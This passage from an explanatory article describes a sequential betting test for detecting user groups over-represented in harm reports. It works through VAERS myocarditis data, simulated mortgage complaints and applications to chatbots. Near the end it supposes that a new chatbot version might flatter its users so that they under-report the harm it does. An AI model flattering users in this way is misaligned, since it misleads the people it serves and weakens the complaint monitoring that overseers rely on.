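Suppose the group makes up 10% of users and $\beta$ is 2, so $\beta u$ is 0.2. With $\lambda = 1$, a report from the group multiplies the money by 1.8 and any other report multiplies it by 0.8. If the group's true share of reports is 20%, the average multiplier is $0.2 \times 1.8 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 1$, so the bettor has no advantage. If it is 40%, the average multiplier is 1.2 and the money tends to grow.

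The program keeps the logarithm of the money, $\omega$, which it updates after report number $t$ by

$$\omega_t = \omega_{t-1} + \ln\left[1 + \lambda_t (I_t - \beta u)\right],$$

where $I_t$ is 1 if the report came from the group and 0 if it did not. It chooses each $\lambda_t$ from earlier reports only, betting more when the group has been turning up often. It flags the group when

$$\omega_t > \ln\left(\frac{\text{number of groups}}{\alpha}\right),$$

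where $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of ever flagging any group wrongly. With 29 groups and $\alpha = 0.1$, the dollar has to grow to $290, and the threshold is $\ln 290$, or 5.67.

Ville's inequality allows the administrator to check the results after every report. In a game that gives the player no advantage, the chance that one dollar ever grows to $290 is at most 1 in 290. Otherwise, a player could make money on average by stopping at $290, which such a game rules out. With 29 groups, the chance that any of them reaches $290 by luck is at most $29/290$, or 10%, however long the scheme runs. Testing many groups raises the threshold relatively little because the threshold depends on the natural logarithm of the dollar target. It is 2.3 for one group and about two and a half times that for 29.

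In the example with a true share of 40%, the logarithm grows by about 0.10 per report when $\lambda$ is 1, so the alarm would come after about 56 reports. An administrator who gets a quick alarm can rerun the test on the same reports with a higher $\beta$ to see how large the over-representation is.

### Young men and myocarditis

The researchers tried the method on VAERS reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination. They took the reports in the order in which they had arrived, divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, and set $\alpha$ at 0.1. They compared the betting test with two versions of a simpler test, which counts each group's reports and sounds the alarm when the count is far enough above $\beta u$ times the total. One version has an exact guarantee against false alarms, and the other relies on an approximation that is reliable only for large numbers of reports. With $\beta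 = 2$, the results were:

| | Men aged 18–29 | Males aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Betting test | 61 reports (23 March 2021) | 241 reports (8 May) |
| Counting test, exact | 69 reports (28 March) | 530 reports (30 May) |
| Counting test, approximate | 34 reports (22 February) | 256 reports (10 May) |

All three tests first flagged young men, the group that later studies identified as most affected. The betting test needed 80 reports to do this with $\beta = 3$. The researchers also ran it with $\beta = 2$ on the reports in 100 random orders. It flagged some group within the first 100 reports in about 80 of those orders, so the early alarm didn't depend on a lucky order.

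However, the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis and searched only reports that mentioned it. They suggest that case studies from early 2021 could have prompted someone to do the same. The dates therefore show how quickly the test could have found the affected group once somebody suspected myocarditis, but not how quickly it would have detected the illness without that suspicion.

The researchers also had to estimate the groups' shares. The government published vaccination rates by age and by sex, but not for combinations of the two, so they multiplied one by the other. That assumes vaccinated people of every age had the same ratio of men to women. The test's guarantee also holds only if each share is right at the time of the report, and boys aged 12 to 15 could not get the vaccine until May.

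### Mortgage refusals

Vaccine reports are an easy test, since doctors diagnose myocarditis and must report some cases. For a harder one, the researchers used 2019 mortgage applications to three large American lenders. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to income. Martinez and Kirchner had earlier found racial disparities in approvals even among financially healthy applicants. Because the data include every applicant, the researchers could calculate each group's true relative risk.

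The complaints were simulated in three ways because there were no real ones. In the first, the probability that a refused applicant complained ranged from 90% for the financially healthiest to 10% for the weakest. In the second, every refused applicant complained. In the third, the probability ranged from 10% for the healthiest to 90% for the weakest. The table shows the average results of the betting test over 100 random orders, with 115 groups defined by sex, race and age.

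| Who complains most | Largest true $b$ | Reports needed, $\beta = 1.2$ | True relative risk of flagged group | Reports needed, $\beta = 1.8$ | True relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financially healthy applicants | 1.4 | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone equally | 2.3 | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Financially weak applicants | 2.7 | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

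(With $\beta = 1.8$ and mostly healthy complainants, one of the 100 runs had raised no alarm after 40,000 reports.)

The groups that the betting test flagged really did suffer more harm on average, even when most complaints came from people who didn't meet the definition. When weak applicants complained most, alarms came sooner, but the flagged groups had suffered somewhat less harm. The approximate counting test was quicker still and sometimes misleading. With $\beta = 1.6$ and mostly weak complainants, it raised the alarm after 271 reports on average, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of just 1.05. The exact counting test took about three times as long as the betting test. (One sentence in the paper claims the opposite, but its table and its practical advice agree that the betting test is faster.)

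These results are better than the bound $\beta/b$ can explain. The goal was to flag groups with a relative risk of at least 1.2. To guarantee that, $\beta$ would have to be $1.2 \times 1.4 = 1.68$ in the first simulation, 2.76 in the second and 3.24 in the third, but the largest value tested was 1.8. In most of the tests, then, the bound gave no useful guarantee. The flagged groups had suffered more harm because of how complaints and harm happened to be related in these data, and that relationship may not hold in other data.

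In the second simulation, every refused applicant complained, so all groups were equally willing to complain. Yet $b$ still reached 2.3 because groups differed in how many of their refusals met the definition of harm. A group with many justified refusals files many complaints that don't meet that definition, which raises its number of reports per harmful event. An administrator therefore can't set $b$ to 1 just because they believe all users are equally willing to complain.

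The simulated applicants also complained far more often than chatbot users do. The test depends on the number of reports, so a lower reporting rate delays the alarm without making it less reliable. If only 1% of refused applicants complained, 638 reports would require about 64,000 refusals.

### Shares, small groups and harms that affect everyone

The method needs each group's share of users, and an error in that share has the same effect as a difference in reporting. If older people make up 20% of users rather than 16%, their over-representation falls from 1.75 to 1.4 and, with $b = 1.25$, the bound on relative risk falls from 1.4 to 1.12.

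The share also has to be measured in the kind of exposure that matters, such as users or conversations. Suppose one group makes up 20% of users, holds 35% of conversations and files 35% of reports. Its members report 1.75 times as often as the average user, but no more often than average per conversation. They may be suffering more harm simply because they use the chatbot more. That could be a good reason to help them, but it would not show that the chatbot treats them worse.

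Small groups take much longer to detect. For example, in a scheme with 115 groups, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1.4$, a group that files twice its share of reports would trigger the alarm after about 210 reports if it has 20% of users, but after about 6,100 if it has 1%. These figures assume that the administrator could choose the best fixed bet from the start. People with a rare heart condition could suffer twice the average harm for years before a small scheme detected it. Merging them with a larger group would speed up detection only if that group suffered similar harm.

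A harm that affects everyone equally doesn't show up, because each group's share of reports matches its share of users. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 seems to have been roughly this kind of harm. To detect it, an administrator would have to compare versions of the chatbot or compare the number of complaints per conversation before and after the update.

### Publicity and organised campaigns

A news story can change who reports harm without changing who suffers it. The European Medicines Agency notes that reports about a medicine may suddenly increase for reasons other than increased harm, including publicity about an unfounded concern, schemes that encourage patients to report, and duplicate reports. Fusaroli and colleagues add reports connected with lawsuits. A law firm looking for clients harmed by a chatbot could similarly increase reports about that chatbot.

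The reporting odds ratio gives some protection against the effects of publicity. If a television programme about system A doubles complaints of every kind, A has 80 about self-harm and 720 about other things, and its ratio is still 5.4. But if the programme is about A and self-harm, and doubles only the self-harm complaints, the ratio rises to 10.9. The agency can check how much a signal depends on publicity by removing the reports that followed it. If 20 of the original 40 self-harm complaints arrived in the fortnight after a broadcast, removing only those 20 lowers the ratio to 2.7, with an interval from 1.6 to 4.6. The signal remains even though this test is strict, since it keeps A's other complaints from the same fortnight.

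Comparing shares of reports does not correct for publicity that reaches one group more than others. Suppose a group has 20% of users and files 200 of 1,000 reports. If a campaign persuades its members to file 250 more, the group has 450 of 1,250 reports, or 36%, and is over-represented by a factor of 1.8. Publicity can also hide a real problem, and a company's supporters could use it this way deliberately. If a group with 20% of users had filed 350 of 1,000 reports, a campaign that brought in 750 reports from other people would reduce its share to 20%.

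Campaigns also undermine the test's guarantee against false alarms. The guarantee requires that, if the group is not over-represented, the chance that the next report comes from it never exceeds $\beta u$, whatever came before. When one member's post prompts ten friends to file reports, that chance jumps. For a group with 10% of users in a new scheme with 29 groups, $\beta = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the researchers' rule for choosing bets would raise the alarm after 11 consecutive reports from the group. The first report moves $\lambda$ to its maximum, and each of the next ten multiplies the money by 1.8. An administrator could reduce this risk by accepting one report per account and counting reports that arrive through the same link as one.

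Dai and colleagues ask whether administrators should publish results while reports are still coming in. Publishing them might encourage people with similar experiences to come forward, but later reports would then depend on earlier ones.

An administrator can't ignore every organised report, because some campaigns help people report real harm. In 2020 and 2021 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used a browser extension to collect people's experiences of YouTube's recommendations. According to Dai and colleagues, the study found that recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of the videos people regretted watching, and that people who didn't speak English were the worst affected. These experiences aren't false just because Mozilla chose the subject and gathered the reports.

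An administrator who read a random sample of a flagged group's reports would discover an organised set of invented complaints, at least if they could see the transcripts. The sample would not show whether the group reports real harm more readily than others. For that, the administrator would need to estimate each group's reporting rate separately, for example from a random sample of its conversations.

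### Whether anyone has tried this on an AI assistant

Neither paper reports running the sequential test on complaints about a deployed AI assistant. In June 2026 Dai and colleagues still described the reporting scheme for loan decisions as hypothetical and the one for ChatGPT as speculative. The closest real example is the hospital's AI scribe. The researchers who studied it had complaints from clinicians, but they grouped them by content afterward and did not test for over-represented groups as reports arrived.

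Dai and some of the same colleagues have also studied three years of posts on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum. They found that posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support seemed to increase substantially after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and that an observer could have detected the change almost as it happened. But without data on how people used ChatGPT, they could not establish how common this use was or what had caused the increase.

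A company could start with groups whose shares it knows exactly. The researchers point out that groups don't have to be demographic, and suggest testing whether one batch of a medicine draws too many reports. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a version of the model or a feature such as memory. If the company assigns versions to users at random, each version gets a similar mix of cautious and complaining people, so the company no longer needs a large $\beta$ to allow for differences between users.

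Suppose a new version handles 10% of conversations and produces twice as many complaints per conversation as the old one, and so accounts for 18% of complaints. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a single comparison and the best fixed bet, the test would need about 610 complaints to flag the new version when $\beta = 1.5$, but only about 75 when $\beta = 1$. Random assignment can't correct for a version's effect on how willing people are to complain. If the new version flatters its users, they may report less of the harm it does, and the test could flag the safer version.
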